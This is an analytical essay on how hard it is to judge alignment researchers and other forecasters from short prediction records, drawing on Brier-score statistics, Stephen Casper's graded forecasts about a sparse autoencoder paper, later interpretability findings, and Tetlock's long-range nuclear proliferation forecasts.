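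The mix of claims also affects the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but does no better than 50% on the coin tosses, gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no insight into the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10 and appears much better. If only a few speculative agendas ever succeed, a funder might care most about finding someone who can spot them, but the average Brier score could rank that person second.

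### The best record in a large field

A funder is more likely to look for the best record among many researchers than to compare two, and the more researchers there are, the more likely it is that one of them comes first by luck. MacKay's mathematics department at York held a contest on the 2010 football World Cup, in which staff gave probabilities for each of 64 matches. MacKay won by 0.002, ahead of the head of department, who had just submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin exceeds 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He could determine the ranks of the top 15 to 20 entrants only to within three to five places.

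Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated larger contests with 100 questions each. When two forecasters had typical errors of 10 and 15 percentage points, the more accurate one won 78% of the time. In a contest among 300 forecasters whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

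The best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities, so their scores are almost identical. Forecasters with moderate errors do worse on average, but there are many of them and their scores vary more, so a few happen to err in the direction of what occurred. When Aldous gave every contestant a typical error of at least 5, 10 or 15 points, good forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect.

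His model assumes that contestants err independently. As he acknowledges, real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers. The problem is still likely to be serious for a funder who compares several dozen alignment researchers, because none will have close to 100 settled claims.

### Calibration curves from ten claims

Calibration curves need even more data, because each bin needs enough claims of its own. If a perfectly calibrated researcher makes ten claims at 70%, she should expect seven to come true, but anything from four to ten is unremarkable. Three or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time, while all ten would come true nearly 3% of the time.

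This range is wide enough to hide large errors. If only half of the claims that a researcher puts at 70% come true in the long run, he is badly overconfident, but ten such claims will still produce between four and ten successes 83% of the time. He would need about 44 claims in that bin to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Filling five bins of that size would take 220 claims, or 110 years at two claims a year.

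Murphy's split of the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty has a related problem. Merkle and Hartman note that its terms are biased estimates of their large-sample values. In small groups of forecasts, the observed frequencies differ from the true ones by chance. The formulas square these differences, so positive and negative ones do not cancel, and both miscalibration and discrimination come out too high on average.

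The bias can be larger than the quantities themselves. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 20 settled claims, four each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, has a true miscalibration of zero, but the formula will give her 0.0425 on average, as if every forecast had been about 21 points off. Someone who sorts 20 coin tosses into five equal groups at random has no true discrimination, but his measured discrimination will average 0.05. That is more than the 0.04 Ben earned through real insight in the earlier example of twenty agendas.

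Siegert tested a correction for this bias that two other statisticians had proposed. In 100 simulated experiments with 250 forecasts each, the usual formula overstated discrimination by an average of 0.0032, against a true value of 0.029. The correction cut the average error by about 90%. But it can produce impossible values, such as a negative miscalibration, and it makes no adjustment for a group that contains only one forecast, so it would adjust none of the groups for a researcher who has made six claims at six different probabilities.

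### Twenty claims that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far treat claims as independent, but many claims about alignment would turn out true or false together. Faster progress in AI, a large grant or a flaw in one popular method could decide a dozen of them at once. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, guidance for weather forecasters, warns that scores are especially uncertain when samples are small or the data are not independent, and both conditions apply here.

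If the outcomes of any two claims have a correlation of r, then n claims carry only as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. Twenty claims correlated at 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about three.

If two claims each have an 80% chance of coming true and their correlation is 0.3, the second has an 86% chance if the first comes true and a 56% chance if it doesn't. A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme, and two claims about the same interpretability method might well be more closely linked.

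Adding more claims of the same kind doesn't help much either. A hundred claims with a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 3.26 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1/r, or 3.33. Even at a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20, well short of the 56 needed to tell an 80% forecaster from someone who says 50%. The limit reaches 56 only if the correlation is below 0.018.

This formula fits a contest in which one forecaster is more optimistic than the other about every claim, so a good decade for alignment favours the optimist on all twenty. If each forecaster is more optimistic on about half of the claims, a good decade helps both, and the record is more informative than the formula suggests. Contest designers should therefore look for claims on which the usual optimist is the more pessimistic of the two, such as claims about a rival research agenda.

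### How well one score predicts another

Tournament organisers can also measure luck by checking whether people who score well on one set of questions also score well on another. They usually express this score reliability as a correlation, where 1 means the first set of scores predicts the second exactly and 0 means it doesn't help predict the second.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, measured how consistently 515 members of the Good Judgment Project, a team in the US intelligence tournament, scored across different questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21 each, and scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. The correlation was 0.83 when they counted only each person's last forecast on a question, perhaps because some people consistently put more effort into updating. It was 0.68 when they counted only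 the first forecast. The first-forecast figure is the closest comparison for alignment, where people tend to make a claim once and not update it.

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the number of questions. If a test has reliability R, a test of the same kind that is K times as long should have reliability

KR/(1 + (K − 1)R)

Given a reliability of 0.68 with 21 or 22 questions, the formula predicts about 0.91 for 100 questions, roughly the number that tournament organisers like to have. K can also be smaller than 1, so the formula works for fewer questions too. It predicts 0.50 for ten questions and 0.33 for five. At 0.50, half of a forecaster's lead over the group average should disappear on the next set of questions.

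These figures look far more hopeful than the 502 claims in the earlier table because they come from an easier comparison. Reliability depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill, and a public tournament attracts both brilliant and careless people, who are easy to tell apart. Alignment researchers who have all studied the subject for years probably differ less. With ten questions and a reliability of 0.50, skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores. If the spread of skill were half as wide, its variance would be a quarter as large and the reliability would drop to 0.20.

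The formula also assumes that all the questions draw on the same ability. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) reports simulations of short tests in which the formula's predictions were off by at most 0.02 when a test measured one ability. When a test measured five abilities, the largest errors were between 0.03 and 0.12. Forecasting whether an agenda will succeed might require several abilities, such as judging a theory, estimating how fast engineers will work and guessing what companies will adopt.

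Other records are less encouraging than the split halves. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' ranks on Good Judgment Project leaderboards from one season to the next correlated at only 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another, although a season had over 100 questions. In the first season of a later US government tournament, volunteers' scores on two sets of 94 questions correlated at 0.36, though the sample included anyone who had made at least five forecasts. Among paid online workers in that tournament's second season, the correlation between two sets of questions was 0.54. A funder wants to predict performance over the coming years, so the correlation between seasons may be the better guide.

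Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used sets of only six questions, about the number of resolved forecasts a prolific alignment researcher might have. They asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as an exchange rate by assigning probabilities to five ranges. They estimated reliability from how consistently people performed within a set, and it was between 0.06 and 0.56, depending on the questions.

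They also tried a format that fixed the probabilities and asked for the values, rather than fixing the ranges and asking for probabilities. A participant would give, for instance, a number that she thought the exchange rate had a 5% chance of falling below, and others for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Reliability was much higher, between 0.54 and 0.76, with the same number of questions. Some participants misunderstood the task and gave values in the wrong order, but alignment researchers could presumably learn it.

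This suggests an easy way to improve claims about agendas. In the earlier example of a resolvable claim, an interpretability team had to sort at least 18 of 20 models correctly. Under a yes-or-no forecast, 17 correct answers and 3 correct answers count as the same failure. If researchers forecast the number of correct answers instead, a single settled claim would show how far off each of them was. But it would still be one claim about one agenda, and it would not settle any sooner.

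### Weak evidence is still evidence

The 5% significance level is meant to protect scientists from announcing false discoveries, and a funder who has to choose an adviser this year can act on much weaker evidence. In the ten-claim contest between the 80% forecaster and the 70% forecaster, backing whoever is ahead picks the better forecaster 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The natural way to use weak evidence is the likelihood ratio. Each outcome multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. When a claim comes true, the odds in favour of the 80% forecaster rise by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. When one fails, they fall by a factor of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so if the true chance is 80%, the average gain per claim is

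0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257

This is also her expected lead in the logarithmic score, which MacKay identifies as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 116 claims. Against a rival who says 50%, the average gain is 0.193, and it takes about 16 claims. At two claims a year, the first contest takes 58 years and the second takes 8, compared with 251 and 28 years under the significance test.

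Part of this improvement comes from using a weaker standard. After 116 claims, the odds will have reached 20 to 1 only about half the time, and about 220 claims would be needed for an 80% chance of getting there. The likelihood ratio also assumes that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. If the true chance is 75%, halfway between their forecasts, the odds will barely move on average, however many claims settle.

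Short records can still be useful under this approach. If eight of ten claims come true, the odds favor the 80% forecaster by 1.3 to 1 over the 70% forecaster, and by 6.9 to 1 over someone who says 50%. A funder who began with no preference would then be 56% confident in the 80% forecaster in the first case and 87% in the second. So within five years or so, a record could help separate a researcher with real insight from one with none, though it could do little to separate two well-informed researchers. A funder who reads their arguments carefully may easily learn something that outweighs odds of 1.3 to 1.

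Correlation between claims considerably weakens the evidence against the person who says 50%. Twenty independent claims would typically give odds of 47 to 1 against that person. If the claims are correlated at 0.3 and carry only as much information as three independent ones, the odds are closer to 1.8 to 1. A funder who multiplies the ratios as if the claims were independent will be far too confident.

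A funder who runs an ordinary significance test after each claim resolves, and stops as soon as it favours one forecaster, will declare a winner too often. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops methods that remain valid however often the funder checks the results, and applies them to the forecasts that FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers made for 25,165 baseball games. Likelihood ratios have a similar guarantee. If the 70% forecaster is exactly right and the claims are independent, there is at most a one in twenty chance that the odds will ever reach 20 to 1 against him.

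Another reader of Bosse's essay wondered whether it matters which of two forecasters people consult if the two are so close that 100 questions can't separate them. Someone replied that being consistently ten points off does matter. Whether it does depends on the decision. If a funder will support an agenda only when its chance of success is at least 75%, she will fund it on the advice of a forecaster who says 80% but not one who says 70%. If her threshold is 50%, she will fund it on either one's advice.

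## Ten predictions about one interpretability paper

In May 2024 the alignment researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and published a probability for each. Most public claims about research agendas lack probabilities and outcomes that will be known soon, but his forecasts had both. Casper was a critic of the field who had written a long series of posts arguing that interpretability tools were struggling to be useful. The paper appeared sixteen days after his forecasts, and he graded them the same day in a LessWrong post, *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024).

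### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model holds its working state as long lists of numbers, some of which are the outputs of individual artificial neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, although researchers had hoped that each would stand for one concept. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so every neuron helps represent many concepts.

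A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the model's list of numbers, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds x from them. In a common version,

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, so only a few features are active on any text. Nobody supplies the concepts in advance. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it stands for, and turn it up or down while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

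In 2023 Anthropic's team had done this with a one-layer toy model. The paper Casper was waiting for applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. It was still unclear whether SAEs would be useful for anything on a real system.

### The forecasts and the verdicts

A later prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces the wording of all ten items. In plainer words, they were:

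| What the paper might do | Forecast | Casper's verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people check whether the texts that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
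| 5. Show that a model running through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar kinds of input, which might remove hidden abilities | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. Use an SAE to flag anomalies of a kind it was never trained to spot | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
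| 9. Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen because a feature made them easy | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Casper expected the paper to include the first three items because other researchers had already published similar results. He thought it less likely to show that SAEs could compete with other techniques on a practical task, which none of those three results would demonstrate.

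### A better score than he should have expected

The squared gaps add up to 0.2226, which gives a Brier score of 0.022. If Casper's probabilities were exactly right, his expected score would be the average of p(1 − p), or 0.104. His actual score was almost five times better than that.

The reason is that every item landed on the side he thought likelier, and no other set of outcomes would have given his ten numbers a lower score. A calibrated forecaster with these probabilities should expect 1.26 surprises, and Casper had none. If the items were independent, the chance of that would be

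0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.25

So one such forecaster in four would get a clean sweep, and the result is no reason to think that Casper was too cautious.

The items were almost certainly not independent, since one team's decisions about one paper settled all ten. If Anthropic had chosen to write about practical applications, several of the last seven might have happened together. In an extreme case, the first three items are as closely linked as their probabilities allow, and so are the last seven. The chance that the first three all happen is then 80%, and the chance that none of the last seven does is 75%. If the two groups are independent of each other, the chance of both outcomes is 60%. The effective sample size is smaller than ten and could be close to two.

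A crude rule that gave 90% to anything researchers had done before and 10% to everything else would have had a Brier score of 0.010, which is better than Casper's. But the rule relies on his line between old and new, and hindsight helps in choosing the numbers. With 80% and 20% it would have scored 0.040, and with 85% and 15% it would have tied with him. If the items are treated as independent, the 90% rule gave the full set of outcomes a probability of 0.35 and Casper gave it 0.25, so the likelihood ratio favours the rule by only 1.4 to 1. The ratio favours Casper by about 255 to 1 over someone who said 50% to everything, but nobody who had read a few interpretability papers would have said 50% to the first item.

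Casper clearly knew which experiments were routine, but it is much harder to tell whether he knew more than that. He rated item 6 five times as likely as item 7, but neither happened, so the outcomes give almost no evidence about whether he was right to separate them. They therefore didn't test his finer judgements, which are the ones a funder would pay for.

People may also remember some forecasts better than others. Casper wrote that he had been wrong about interpretability before, but he didn't list the misses in that post. If a calibrated forecaster published four independent sets like this one, the chance of getting every prediction right in at least one set would be 68%.

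### One disputed verdict

Casper both made the predictions and judged them. Most of his verdicts are easy to accept because the paper plainly contained no experiments of the kind he had described, but items 3 and 6 required judgement.

Anthropic had found features that seemed relevant to safety and had shown that changing them changed the model's behaviour. Casper counted this as a demonstration of a useful type of task, so item 3 came true. He did not count it towards item 6, finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because that item required the fix to be competitive with other methods. A reader, Zack Davis, asked why the steering experiments were not a practical task, or whether the objection was that people could already steer models without SAEs. Casper replied that Anthropic had picked edits that its features made easy, instead of starting from a fixed list, and had not compared SAEs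 with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

The original wording of item 6 is ambiguous. The short statement mentions only finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, but the explanation after it adds that "to be useful" the fix would have to compete with screening the training data. Casper read this as part of the test, which fits the line he had drawn after item 3. Another judge could in good faith have read it as a comment on how useful a success would be.

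Changing a verdict from no to yes raises the total penalty by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. For item 6 that is 0.5, so with ten items Casper's Brier score rises by 0.05, from 0.022 to 0.072. The crude rule's score rises more, from 0.010 to 0.090, because its probability for the item was only 10%. This puts Casper ahead, so whether he beat the crude rule depends on a single debatable verdict.

A stricter judge might have rejected item 3 instead, since Anthropic had hand-picked its examples and had not used them to complete any useful task. That would give Casper a score of 0.082 and the rule 0.090 again. Casper judged item 3 leniently and item 6 strictly. Both choices improved his score and fitted his opinion that the paper had interesting demonstrations but no proof of usefulness. None of this suggests bad faith, and he published his reasons where people could challenge them. But a forecaster who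 judges his own predictions brings the same view of the field to both tasks, so his forecasts and verdicts will tend to agree. An outside judge would have helped, and so would more items, since in a record of 100 the same change to item 6 would have moved the score by only 0.005.

### Casper's grade for the paper

Casper also calculated a score of −0.74, which rates the paper rather than his forecasts. The paper gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability Casper had given that outcome. The three successes added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 points, and the seven failures subtracted a total of 1.00.

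The sum is the number of things that happened minus the number he expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74, and three of the things happened. One commenter compared this to a share price, which can fall after a profitable quarter if investors expected more.

The number would be useless as a grade for forecasters. Someone who knew only the base rate and gave every item 30% would get exactly zero, and so would someone who knew every outcome and gave the first three items 100% and the rest 0%. If a higher score were better, forecasters would do best by giving every item 0%.

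The result is also weak evidence about the paper. If Casper's probabilities were right and the items independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 1.02, so the paper fell short by less than one standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, it had a 43% chance of doing three things or fewer. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed and began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing", the use of safety research for publicity. His stronger argument for this was that the company advertised its results heavily without testing them against other methods. The −0.74 has no bearing on that argument. Some readers thought he was too harsh. One replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment.

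### From one paper to the whole agenda

Later in 2024 Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour, which help show how far his ten predictions were from a claim about a whole research agenda. In the lowest tier, researchers offer an interpretation and treat it as established. In the second, they use it to make a simple prediction and test that. The third consists of toy or hand-picked demonstrations of something useful. Work in the fourth tier has to compete with other methods at a useful task, and work in the fifth has to reduce the risks from AI, after allowing for any help it gives to people who want to make AI more powerful.

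By this scheme, Casper had forecast that Anthropic's paper would reach the third tier but no higher. He thought that the field had barely reached the fourth tier and that nobody had reached the fifth. His best example of the fourth was a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. A funder who backs interpretability for safety is counting on fifth-tier results, which none of the ten items covered.

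The forecasts also combined two questions, because a paper can report a success only if the team tries the experiment and the experiment works. Two people could each give item 4 a 20% chance for different reasons. One might think that Anthropic is likely to try it (80%) but unlikely to succeed (25%), while the other thinks that Anthropic is unlikely to try it (25%) but would probably succeed (80%). They would get the same penalty of 0.04 despite disagreeing sharply about how useful SAEs are. Casper's comments show that he was often thinking about what Anthropic would choose to do. For example, he thought the company was interested in item 9 but was not working on it yet. So some of his accuracy came from predicting one team's plans over sixteen days.

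Casper then listed eight possible achievements for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, each of which had to be competitive with suitable alternatives. He gave 60% to fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the training data, and between 10% and 20% to each of the others. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile test. He said his team would probably publish any one of the eight achievements at once, but might equally publish a negative result or a paper with no application. He advised using dates instead. Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 165%, or an average of 1.65 achievements in the paper, which did not seem too many to him, though he accepted that the criticism had some force. A forecast about the next paper can be checked quickly, but the result depends on how researchers divide their work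 into papers.

The Manifold market would resolve yes if at least eight of the original ten items happened publicly by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a yes required at least five of the other seven. At one point the market stood at 16%. If the seven items were equally likely and independent, that price would imply a chance of about 45% for each, far above Casper's numbers for the single paper. This estimate is rough because fewer than twenty people traded, using play money, and if the items tended to happen together, lower individual chances could also produce 16%.

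The market settled as "no" on 2 June 2025. Its creator wrote that he presumed the condition had not been met, and waited a few days in case anyone disagreed. A "no" means only that fewer than five of the seven had happened. Four competitive applications within a year would have been excellent news for SAEs, but the market would still have settled as "no". Seven separate questions, each settled on the same day, would have required little extra effort from traders and provided much more information.

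### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Other evidence from 2025 bears more directly on the agenda. Researchers had begun to make the comparisons that Casper had found missing from Anthropic's paper, often using linear probes as the baseline. To build a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available, researchers take labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that separates the two groups. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than such simple baselines. SAEs had at first looked promising for spotting faulty data and misleading patterns in it, but methods without SAEs could achieve similar results.

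Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious safety problems, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by tricks that the detector had not seen in training. They thought SAEs might have an advantage here because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in the training data.

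The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about twenty features fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. These results, together with other groups' negative results, led the team to put fundamental SAE research aside, at least for a time.

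Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as one tool among several. SAEs had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. They also warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that more work would fix. Anthropic kept working on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June presented a new kind of SAE and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

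These results support Casper's complaint of May 2024 that nobody had shown SAEs to be competitive, but he had become more hopeful about SAEs in the months between. Besides giving the 60% in his second set, he had called a market's 63% chance that SAEs would beat the alternatives on some practical task within a year surprisingly low. One success in a narrow setting might be enough to meet that condition, and Smith and colleagues mention a few. Still, a funder who had followed Casper because of the clean sweep would have been encouraged about SAEs not long before one of the leading teams moved away from them.

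The reason for building SAEs has since come into question as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped spread the idea of superposition, went further. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He reinterpreted a famous neuron in an image model, which fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. He also estimated that in one language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. If he is right, researchers can study networks without first training an SAE to untangle them.

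*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports measurements from another model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of that model's expert neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

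Specialists disagreed about how much this changed. Neel Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and said Cammarata defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also worried that knowing part of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture, because neurons could mean something else in combination, Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work important but the excitement overdone, and noted that the figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7% of neurons understood in 2023 to 90% were not comparable.

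In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) studied 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons it needed for each token, or piece of text. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A forecast made in 2024 that "larger models will be easier to interpret" would now be true if judged by the share of neurons and false if judged by the number.

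In November 2026 Anthropic also published two studies by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Part 2 (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made the kind of comparison Casper had wanted in his reply to Davis. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, as SAEs had been, but better than keyword searches. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model.

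On Casper's scale, the steering and auditing results arguably belong in the fourth tier. It is less clear how to score forecasts against them. Someone who predicted in 2024 that interpretability would produce competitive tools could count these results as a success, but someone who predicted the same of SAEs could not. The tools use neurons, and the argument for using neurons is partly that SAEs may not be needed. Few people in May 2024 would have thought the difference between the two predictions worth recording.

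## Nuclear and border forecasts scored after 25 years

Researchers can avoid the long wait by scoring forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and found it difficult to learn much from those forecasts.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters wrote that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only from age 15. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was seldom a simple baseline, such as a poll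 of educated laypeople, for judging how hard the questions had been.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study that aimed to score at least 400 old forecasts, but its method treated each one as a guess about when something would first happen. One 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

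Forecasting websites record probabilities and dates, but they have not existed for long. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions for which forecasts made five years before resolution could be scored.

### The questions and the forecasters

Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project came closest to avoiding these problems. Most of its questions had horizons of one to five years, but Tetlock had added a few of 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), partly at Muehlhauser's urging and with some funding from Open Philanthropy.

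Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988, including four experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were proliferation experts and nine were experts on borders and secession, and a forecaster could be both. Forecasters classified themselves, although in 1997 they could claim expertise only if they had written about the topic. The others were highly educated generalists.

In each round, the forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, including "any terrorist group". They gave the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as a secession in Canada or a new boundary between Russia and Ukraine. They answered anonymously, in steps of ten percentage points, and spent about a minute on each country.

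Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Iceland's nuclear plans would have been too easy to predict, and who would be US president 25 years later would have been too hard.

### Where expertise helped

The table shows average Brier scores. The last column gives the score a forecaster would have received by assigning every case the true base rate for its horizon, which nobody could have known at the time.

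| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Experts | Generalists | Base rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Across all horizons, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. The border experts had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

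The proliferation experts were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

Under Murphy's split of the Brier score, the difference between experts and generalists comes almost entirely from discrimination (0.046 for the experts and 0.023 for the generalists). Miscalibration was 0.002 and 0.003, respectively. This is encouraging because discrimination is what a funder most needs.

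The tiny miscalibration terms are less impressive than they look, because good calibration is easy when events are rare. Only 8% of the nuclear questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who gave 0% to every question would have had a miscalibration of 0.08², or about 0.006, and no discrimination. About 7.5% of the experts' nuclear forecasts were above 50%. If all of these had been 20 points off, the error would have added only 0.003 to their score.

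### A large table built on three events

The five positive outcomes at 25 years come from three events. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because forecasters judged them in both 1988 and 1997. Including the shorter horizons brings the total to ten positive outcomes, half of them for Pakistan. The three events were not fully independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's within the year.

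By a rough calculation from the published averages, more than half of the experts' lead comes from these ten outcomes. The rest comes from their giving lower probabilities to countries that never went nuclear.

To test whether the lead was due to chance, Tetlock and colleagues averaged each group's penalties for every combination of country, round and horizon. This gave 126 pairs of scores. The experts were ahead by 0.40 standard deviations, and a paired t-test gave a t-value of 4.50. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than one time in a thousand.

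But the 126 pairs cover only 23 countries and groups, most of which appear six times. Someone who overrates Nigeria's chance of building a bomb within ten years will probably overrate it over 25 years too. The t-value is the size of the lead times the square root of the number of pairs, so counting related pairs as independent inflates it. If all the pairs for a country carried the same information, the effective sample size would be 23 and the t-value 0.40 × √23, or 1.9, slightly below the 2.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the correlation between a country's pairs were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 39 and the t-value 2.5, which is significant.

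The experts' advantage is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than "less than once in a thousand" suggests. Their lead over the base-rate forecast was only 0.22 standard deviations, which would give a t-value of about 1.1 with 23 independent cases.

Comparing people rather than countries is more reassuring. In 1997, the average expert beat the average generalist by more than one standard deviation of individual scores, so one or two brilliant experts are unlikely to explain the result. This suggests that the experts knew something about these particular countries that the generalists did not. The comparison can't show whether the experts would have done as well if different countries had acquired nuclear weapons.

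The answers were also coarse. Forecasters who thought an event had a 4% chance had to choose between 0% and 10%, and the instructions were to round down when closer to zero. As a result, 65% of all judgements in the study were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it hides any skill at telling a 1% risk from a 4% risk, a skill that would matter to anyone comparing several speculative agendas.

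Tetlock and colleagues report that experts also did better on the hard cases, in response to the possible objection that they did well because most countries were easy to rule out. This held even when the hard cases were defined narrowly as the three countries that went nuclear. But a test restricted to events that happened rewards high probabilities, so an alarmist who gave every country a 100% chance would get the best score. The broader definitions, which add Iran and other states that caused concern in 1997, are fairer because they include countries that did not go nuclear.

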